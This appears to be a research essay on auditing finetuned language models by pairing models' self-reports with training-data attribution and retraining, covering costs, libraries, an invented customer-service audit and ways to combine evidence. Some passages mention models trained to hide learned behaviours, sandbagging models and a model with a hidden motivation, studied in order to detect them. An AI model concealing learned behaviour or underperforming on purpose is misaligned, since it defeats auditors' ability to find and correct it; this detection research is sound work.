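If σ is 5 percentage points, detecting an effect of 1 point takes 400 runs, and detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes 40,000. At one GPU-hour per run and $3 per hour, those runs cost $1,200 and $120,000 respectively. Few single examples in a large dataset have an effect as big as 1 point. An auditor who instead divides the data into about twenty groups and looks for effects of at least 2 points needs about 100 runs, which cost about $300.

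Every saved model also has to answer the prompts for each new query. With 400 models and 100 answers from each, a judge has to score 40,000 answers. For the regression, Ilyas and colleagues found that most ready-made programs were too slow or used too much memory for their image datasets.

TRAK replaces most of the training runs with gradient calculations. *DsDm* (2024) used it to estimate datamodels for language models with 125 million parameters, and gives the cost as

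(models × examples used to train each) + (models × examples scored) + queries

measured in passes forwards and backwards through the model. With four models, the total was about 1.2 billion passes. Training each model took about 7% of the computation, and computing gradients for the examples took about 73%. For an auditor with a small finetuning dataset, both parts would be far smaller.

### What current libraries can handle

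Bergson can run gradient similarity on a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model, using one machine with eight A100 GPUs. It also includes MAGIC, the unrolling method that follows the whole training run. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model finetuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology that could be misused. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003.

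MAGIC is also much more accurate than the methods that need less compute, at least on small models. Quirke and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 400 times on different data to measure linear datamodeling scores.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

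They recommend the method closest to full unrolling that an auditor has the resources to run. When an auditor has many queries to run, they suggest EK-FAC or TrackStar, because both can reuse stored gradients.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) presents a library that runs EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs. In the paper's tests, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It scored about 84 sequences of 512 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second with the largest. At those rates, scoring 25,000 sequences would take about 5 minutes with the smaller model and 75 minutes with the larger.

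These times are not directly comparable with Rosser and Lee's two hours, because Rosser and Lee used examples of up to 8,192 tokens and dattri-LLM compressed the gradients heavily. The speed tests also don't show that the rankings for the largest models are accurate, because Liu and colleagues used retraining to check accuracy only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 512 short sequences.

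A developer who plans ahead can reduce the compute needed by using Bergson to save gradients during an ordinary finetuning run, which makes the run an estimated 17% slower. LoRA greatly reduces the storage these gradients need. At two bytes per number, the full gradients of one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix for 25,000 examples take up about 840 gigabytes, compared with about 6.6 gigabytes with rank-16 LoRA.

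### When an adapter becomes cheaper than attribution

If an adapter costs F to build and a to use, and attribution costs b per audit, the two cost the same after

k = F / (b − a)

audits. The prices in this example are illustrative and assume a 70-billion-parameter model. Building the adapter takes 600 finetuned models at $30 each, including their data, plus $2,000 to train the adapter itself, for a total of $20,000. Each use costs $10. Attribution on 25,000 examples costs $500 for the curvature and $50 for each of ten queries, or $1,000 per audit. The adapter becomes cheaper at the 21st audit, since 20,000/990 is about 20.2.

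| Change to the example | Audit at which the adapter becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 21st |
| The adapter needs only 40% as many finetuned models | 10th |
| Each attribution audit includes six retraining runs at $200 each | 10th |
| Each adapter audit includes $200 of tests to check its reports | 26th |
| Each dataset has 1,000 examples, and attribution costs $40 | 667th |
| Someone has already published a suitable adapter | 1st |

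The size of the datasets matters most in deciding whether to build an adapter. A company that lets thousands of customers finetune the same model could easily justify building one, but a developer with a few small datasets could not, especially if it expects to change its base model within a year.

The comparison is also limited because the two results often aren't interchangeable. An auditor who needs to know which examples to delete will still have to run attribution or a judge after reading the adapter's report.

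### Who can use which method

Cost matters only if the auditor has the access a method requires.

| Method | Training data | Model access | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questioning | Not needed | API is enough | Not needed |
| Introspection adapter | Not needed | Weights | Not needed |
| LLM judge reading the data | Needed | None | Not needed |
| Activation filter | Needed | Weights, before or after finetuning | Not needed |
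| EK-FAC or TrackStar | Needed | Weights | Only the final one |
| SOURCE | Needed | Weights | Several from the run |
| MAGIC | Needed | Starting weights and the training procedure | It makes its own by rerunning training |
| Datamodel | Needed | A way to finetune repeatedly, which can be an API | Not needed |

An outsider with only an API (a service that returns a model's answers but not its weights) can question the model and test its behaviour. They would need the provider's help to attach an adapter. If they also have the data and the provider sells finetuning, they can run retraining tests or fit a datamodel, because neither requires gradients.

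An auditor can use more methods when the developer has published the weights. If only the weights are public, the auditor can use an adapter, provided one exists for the base model. If the data is public too, as for Tülu 3, the auditor can use every method in the table except those that depend on lost checkpoints. The auditor can repeat the finetuning to get new checkpoints, but attribution then explains the new run, which may differ from the original.

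An auditor who has a model's weights but not its finetuning data may be able to find substitute data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after finetuning and uses gradients to choose matching texts from a very large web collection. Models trained on the chosen texts did well at the original task even when none of the texts came from the real dataset. The substitute could suggest what kind of data the developer used, but it could not identify a particular mislabelled example and might miss a small group of examples such as Tülu 3's identity prompts.

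### Attribution with only the final model

Someone who has the data and the final weights, but can't repeat the training, can't directly measure what an example contributed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead. They continue training from the final weights, both with and without the example z, and compare the results:

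E[f(after more training on S) − f(after more training on S without z)]

where S is the dataset, f measures the behaviour, and E is the average over random orderings of the data. Both versions get extra training, so the comparison cancels out the effect of training for longer.

Sensitivity can differ from contribution. If an example taught the model a habit early in finetuning and the model now predicts that example almost perfectly, further training may change the habit very little, with or without the example. Sensitivity is most useful to someone who wants to repair a downloaded model with more training.

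This measurement takes a lot of compute. For one text model, Wei and colleagues tested 50 examples with 100 random orderings each, which required 5,000 further training runs. They then checked how well methods that need less compute matched the results. Gradient similarity matched best at first but got worse as the extra training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched as well as gradient similarity at its best.

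All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. The models were small, and the text model was a sentiment classifier, so large language models may behave differently. Even so, an outsider who runs EK-FAC on a downloaded model should treat its ranking as only a rough guide, even to sensitivity.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on both self-report and attribution comes from finetuning on prompt-response pairs. It probably carries over fairly well to preference training, which also uses a fixed dataset. Goodfire traced harmful compliance to particular preference pairs, which is direct evidence for attribution. Introspection adapters also worked on models that had been through preference training, including DPO, but that training mostly taught the models to hide behaviours they had learned from other finetuning.

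Data attribution is harder for reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. Each attempt at a task, called a rollout, depends on the model's weights at the time, so changing an early rollout can change all the later ones. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes this stage of training as a critical gap in attribution research. It uses attribution during training to filter out rollouts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which is a different task from explaining a finished model.

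Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution could find the rollouts that taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model a planted behaviour. As a control, Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size, without using the behaviour. This ranking did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. When Nautiyal controlled for the text's fluency, the results for individual rollouts changed from run to run.

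This result comes from only one small model, but it is a reason not to trust a ranking just because it beats random selection. Bergson and dattri-LLM can both compute gradients for reinforcement learning, so auditors can already produce such rankings, but they don't have good evidence that the rankings are accurate.

A developer that wants to investigate a reinforcement learning run later should save the rollouts, their scores and regular checkpoints during training. Repeating the run would probably generate different rollouts, and those that led to a behaviour in the original model might not appear again.

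## Using each method to check the other

When the finetuning data are a fixed set of examples, an auditor who has the model's weights can ask the model what it learned and trace its behaviour back to the data. The auditor could use each result to check the other. No published study seems to have run both methods on the same finetuned model, so nobody knows how well they work together, and the case for combining them rests on results from studying each one separately.

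Researchers have tested the two methods separately. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapters on hundreds of finetuned models whose data they had built themselves, but they didn't compute influence scores. *Concept Influence* traces traits to training examples, removes the examples and retrains, but doesn't ask any model what it learned. Shenoy and colleagues have published their models and datasets, so other researchers could compute influence scores for them.

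### A description that led to the data

The closest real case comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two more copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds.

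In one conversation, the explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other. This made the researchers suspect that some finetuning pairs had prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language, and they later found such pairs.

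This isn't quite a self-report, because a separately trained copy wrote the explanations, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further than the paper and says these data caused the language switching. That is probably true, but finding data that match a guess is weaker evidence than retraining without them. The case is still a good example of what a description can add to a ranking. Data attribution might have ranked the malformed pairs highest, but it would not have suggested that the model was guessing people's first language.

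### From a report to the training data

An auditor who starts with a self-report could proceed as follows:

1. Ask many open questions and choose one claim that comes up repeatedly.
2. Write test prompts that should bring out the behaviour, and run them on both the finetuned model and the original.
3. Write a rubric for training examples that could have taught the behaviour, and have an LLM judge apply it to the whole dataset.
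4. Rank the training examples by their influence on the behaviour.
5. Read the top examples and count how many the judge marked.
6. Remove the top examples, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

The choice of claim matters because reports are often right about a subject but wrong about the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this with their explanations, and also found that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Repetition is weaker evidence of truth with introspection adapters, which can repeat the same false claim across many answers.

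Step 2 can end the audit early. If the original model shows the behaviour as often as the finetuned one, the finetuning data probably didn't teach it, and ranking the finetuning examples would waste effort. If neither model shows it, the report may be false, or the prompts may lack a trigger. The auditor could still write an example of the reported behaviour and trace that, even though nobody has seen the model behave that way.

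Auditors should write the rubric before they see the ranking, because a person who reads 200 examples will nearly always find something they have in common. A self-report made without access to the data is a prediction about what the top examples will contain, and the ranking can prove it wrong. This prediction may be more valuable to attribution than the query that the report supplies.

The prompts used to build the query should also differ from those used to measure the result. Otherwise, a fall in the behaviour after retraining might be limited to the prompts the auditor used to choose the examples. Luo and colleagues built their query from 300 prompts that appeared in neither the finetuning data nor the final tests.

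### From the training data to a report

An auditor can also use self-description to check attribution. Suppose attribution finds a cluster of examples in which the assistant praises a user's draft before correcting it. The auditor writes a description of the cluster but leaves it out of the questions put to the model.

Shenoy and colleagues use open questions such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" If the answers don't mention praise, the auditor can ask how the model responds when people show it their writing. "Do you flatter people about their writing?" would be a poor question because a model that tends to agree may say yes, and one trained to describe itself favourably may say no, whether or not they flatter people.

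A fairer closed question lists ten descriptions in random order, one of the cluster and nine of clusters from unrelated datasets. A model that guesses at random will choose correctly 10% of the time. But some descriptions sound more like an AI assistant than others, so the right baseline is the original model with the same adapter attached. If the finetuned model chooses correctly 45% of the time and the original 30%, only the 15-point difference is evidence about finetuning.

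Showing the model the examples and asking what they taught it is a different test. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their self-descriptions, lists claims about the effect of training on a given dataset among the things a model might say about itself. Another language model could make the same claim after reading the same examples, so a correct answer would not show that the finetuned model has special knowledge of itself.

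Using self-description to check attribution will miss some real causes. Adapters tend to leave out features that appeared only in users' messages, so a model may fail to confirm a cluster that attribution identified by its prompts. An adapter might also wrongly confirm a cluster because it resembles something in the adapter's own training set.

### Which examples produced the report?

A self-report is itself an output of the model, so an auditor can use it as a query. If f_b is the log-probability of replies that show the behaviour and f_r is the log-probability of the report, the two influence scores for a training example z are

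B(z) = −∇f_bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

R(z) = −∇f_rᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Only the first factor differs, so the second ranking takes little extra compute. Comparing the two rankings shows whether the same examples rank highest in both.

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposed using influence functions in this way for models' claims about consciousness and similar states. Under the proposal, a claim would be more credible if it came mainly from training the model to answer checkable questions about itself, and less credible if it came mainly from science-fiction stories about AIs. The same reasoning applies to a model's claim about a habit it learned in finetuning.

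Some evidence suggests that a model's reports can come from training data about self-description. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in the training data of two families of small models to find out where their statements about consciousness came from. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the initial training text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used for finetuning. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the finetuned models mostly stopped describing themselves as they had learned to. The study used counts rather than influence scores, and its largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. But an auditor who found examples like these at the top of the attribution ranking for a report would have good reason to doubt the report.

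Anthropic used a similar test for ordinary answers, reasoning that if a model only spliced together its training text, the most influential passages would nearly match its output. If the most influential training examples for a model's self-description contain almost the same sentence about an assistant, the model is probably repeating that text. A model's report that it blames customers is more likely to reflect what it learned to do if the most influential examples are replies that blame customers.

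An adapter makes the calculation harder. The auditor can hold the adapter's weights fixed and take gradients only for the finetuned weights, but the ranking then can't include the adapter's own training data, which may be where the claim came from. Subtracting the log-probability of another claim that the adapter often produces would help, because it would cancel out whatever makes both claims more likely. The claim could also come from the initial training. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models' self-descriptions mostly reflect a general picture of AI assistants learned from text about them. If so, the top finetuning examples would explain very little.

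Two random lists of 200 examples from a dataset of 10,000 share four on average. A much larger overlap between the lists for B and R would be evidence that the same data push the model towards both the behaviour and the report. It would not prove that the report describes the behaviour, because some examples have large effects on almost any output, and the same examples will influence both the behaviour and a report that uses the same words. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with an unrelated report and see how much of the overlap remains. Even an overlap specific to the original report could arise because the data made the model more likely to mention a subject in any context.

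A small overlap is harder to interpret. Influence scores are noisy, and a model may need one group of examples to learn a habit and another to learn to describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a comparable difficulty with weights instead of data. The researchers compared the parts of each model behind its decisions with the parts behind its reports. The average similarity, where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.34 in the 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the 32 that didn't. The scores of the two groups overlapped, so a low score was weak evidence of whether a single model reported accurately. The paper also suggests that a model with a low score could describe itself accurately through a mechanism unconnected to its behaviour.

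A behaviour and a model's report of it can share a cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses an experiment in which researchers taught a model to take risks by training only one steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations. The model could still report that it was risk-seeking. Training could change only that vector, so the same examples must have taught the model both the behaviour and the report. Ordinary finetuning changes far more than one vector, and nobody has measured how much the examples that teach a behaviour usually overlap with those that teach the report.

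### An invented audit

The company, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. A maker of kitchen appliances finetunes a model on 10,000 pairs from its customer-service records. With an introspection adapter attached, the finetuned model reports in 36% of its answers that it suggests customers caused the fault themselves. With the adapter attached to the original model, the figure is 8%.

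The auditor writes 400 messages about broken appliances, none of which hints at misuse, and sets half aside for testing. The finetuned model blames the customer in 30% of its replies to the test messages, compared with 4% for the original. The report is therefore right about the behaviour, and the auditor next needs to find which rows of the dataset caused it.

An LLM judge reads the whole dataset and marks 200 rows, or 2% of the data, in which the assistant blames the customer without evidence. The auditor uses the other 200 messages to collect replies that blame the customer and replies that don't, then uses EK-FAC to rank the rows by the difference in their influence on the two kinds of reply. The judge marked 120 of the top 200 rows, compared with about four expected in a random sample of 200.

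This concentration can't be due to chance, but shared wording could explain it. The auditor runs a keyword search with the same replies and finds 90 of the marked rows in its top 200, so a much simpler method could have found most of what EK-FAC found. EK-FAC's ranking leaves 80 marked rows outside the top 200 and puts 80 unmarked rows inside it, which could be hidden causes or mistakes.

The auditor then retrains the model ten times on each of six versions of the data. The last column gives the share of answers in which the model reports the habit when the adapter is attached.

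| Rows removed | Marked rows left | Replies that blame the customer | Answers that report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 30% | 36% |
| 200 at random | 196 | 30% | 35% |
| Top 200 by influence | 80 | 22% | 27% |
| 120 marked rows at random | 80 | 23% | 28% |
| The 80 unmarked rows in the top 200 | 200 | 29% | 36% |
| All 200 marked rows | 0 | 5% | 9% |

Removing the top 200 rows lowers the rate by eight points more than removing 200 at random, so the ranking passes the usual retraining test. But removing 120 randomly chosen marked rows lowers the rate about as much. EK-FAC was good at finding rows that blame the customer, but no better than chance at finding which of them affect the rate most. The unmarked rows near the top of the ranking were mostly mistakes.

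Removing all the marked rows reduces the behaviour almost to the original model's level, and the reports become less frequent too. This joint decrease is better evidence that the reports describe the behaviour than any overlap between rankings. If the model had stopped blaming customers but the claim had still appeared in 36% of the adapter's answers, the claim would have come from something else, perhaps the many conversations about faulty appliances.

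In this example, the developer should delete the rows the judge marked rather than the rows EK-FAC ranked highest. The self-report is why the judge looked for the marked rows.

### When the methods agree and when they don't

Suppose an auditor has a report and a ranking but hasn't retrained yet. If the model reports a behaviour and the top examples match it, the most likely explanation is that the data taught the behaviour. The main alternative is that the auditor built the query from the report. A ranking based on the sentence "the fault was probably yours" will place examples about faults near the top, whether or not the model has learned to blame anyone. The test prompts would usually expose this mistake, because the model wouldn't show the behaviour.

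Sometimes the model reports a behaviour but nothing relevant stands out in the ranking. The report may be false, since current adapters often produce false reports. If the test prompts confirm the behaviour, the original model may already have had it, or finetuning may have elicited it without any particular examples being responsible. It could also come from a slight lean spread over thousands of examples, or from a group of examples so redundant that each gets a low score. Running the original model on the test prompts should show whether the behaviour was inherited, and finetuning on unrelated data should show whether it was elicited.

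Anthropic gives similar reasons for wanting tools that work without the data: the data responsible may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible. It tested its activation explanations on a model with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor without the training data failed in most attempts, but it found the motivation 12–15% of the time with the explanations, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

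The reverse case, in which attribution picks out a convincing cluster but the model never mentions it, is harder to judge. Attribution always ranks some examples highest, and similar examples tend to rank close together, so a cluster is weak evidence that the model learned a habit. But a model might also have a habit and not report it. Its developers may have trained it not to disclose the habit, it may have learned to avoid the words it would need, or the adapter may never have been trained on that type of behaviour. The auditor should write test prompts based on the cluster and judge by how the model behaves.

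If neither method finds anything, the data may be harmless, or both methods may have missed a rare trigger, an inherited behaviour or a subliminally learned trait. Attribution covers only the behaviours that someone chose to query, and an adapter reports some kinds of behaviour much more readily than others. A negative result is therefore most informative about behaviours that the auditor specifically asked about and traced, especially if both methods have found similar behaviours in other models.

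### Combining two likelihood ratios

Test prompts settle the matter when they bring the behaviour out. The auditor needs to combine weaker evidence when a behaviour may be hidden behind an unknown trigger. Let H be the hypothesis that the model has the behaviour, R a report of it, and A a concentration of matching examples at the top of the ranking. Then

odds after both = odds before × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)] × [P(A | R, H) / P(A | R, not H)]

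The second ratio measures how surprising the ranking is given the report. If the two methods make mistakes independently, R drops out of this ratio, and the auditor can multiply the two methods' separate ratios.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the adapter reports the behaviour in 40% of models that have it and 20% of models that don't. That gives a ratio of 2, close to the figure for the sandbagging models. Suppose also that matching examples fill the top of the ranking for 60% of models with the behaviour and 10% of those without it, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 12, which raises a 5% probability to about 39%.

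Now suppose that each method is as accurate as before on its own, but their mistakes tend to occur together. Among models that don't have the behaviour but falsely report it, the ranking looks convincing 40% of the time instead of 10%. The second ratio is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the combined ratio is 3. The same pair of results now raises the probability from 5% to only 14%.

Shared errors also make it less informative when neither method finds a behaviour. If the errors are independent, both methods will find nothing in 24% of models that have the behaviour (0.6 × 0.4) and 72% of those that don't (0.8 × 0.9). Finding nothing with either method then lowers a 5% probability to 1.7%. If the adapter misses every case that attribution misses, the 24% rises to 40%, and the probability falls only to 2.8%. For a behaviour inherited from the base model, finding nothing may hardly change the probability,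 since adapters often miss such behaviours and a ranking of finetuning examples doesn't include their cause.

The two methods probably share errors. Both depend on the same finetuned weights, so a quirk of one training run affects both. The model's self-description often supplies the query for data attribution, and the same LLM judge may score both the self-descriptions and the training examples. An auditor can remove some of this dependence by using different judges and by hiding the self-description from the person who reads the top-ranked examples.

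Adding a second attribution method helps less than it might seem to. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven LoRA-finetuned models and five tasks. It grouped the methods by what each one compares: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or words. Rankings agreed moderately within a group and little between groups. Agreement between a gradient method and a word-matching method is therefore more surprising, and probably stronger evidence, than agreement between two gradient methods.

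The two methods' errors may not be independent. Schoenegger and Roth examined cases where different groups agreed, and some of the agreement seemed to come from overlapping words and prompt artefacts. If all the training examples and queries share a template, even quite different methods can agree because of it.

To replace these invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to run both methods on many models with known behaviours and many harmless ones, and count how often both methods are wrong about the same model. They could use the AuditBench models as the ones with known behaviours. The harmless models should be finetuned on different ordinary datasets, because one harmless model isn't enough to measure how much false alarms vary.

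### Retraining as the final test

Self-report and attribution are both ways to infer from a finished model how the data affected it. Retraining the model on changed data measures the effect, so its result should settle disagreements between the two methods, though it can still be wrong.

Redundancy can hide a real cause. In the invented audit, the marked rows raised the rate of blaming customers from 5% to 30%. If every marked row had contributed equally, removing 120 of the 200 would have lowered the rate to 15%, but it fell only to 22%. An auditor who tried only this removal would have greatly underestimated the rows' effect. Training with all 200 removed gives a better estimate. Adding a suspicious group back to a cleaned dataset also helps, because a group can be enough to produce a behaviour even when removing it changes nothing.

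Random variation between training runs can make a change in the data look like the cause of a difference in behavior when it isn't. Suppose the rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten runs for each version of the data, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/10), or about 1.8 points, so luck alone would very rarely produce a difference of 8 points. With only one run for each version, the standard error is about 5.7 points, and luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

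Luo and colleagues measured the behaviour throughout training and found that some effects were large early on and then faded. An auditor who measures only at the end could miss an effect that would have mattered in a shorter run.

Averages can also mislead when the audited model is unusual. Suppose the audited model shows a behaviour that appears in only three of ten other runs on the full dataset. The self-report and the ranking could both be right about the audited model, even though most retrained models never show the behaviour. The auditor should therefore repeat the original finetuning several times before removing any data. If the behaviour rarely comes back, a lower rate after removal is weak evidence of what caused it in the original model.
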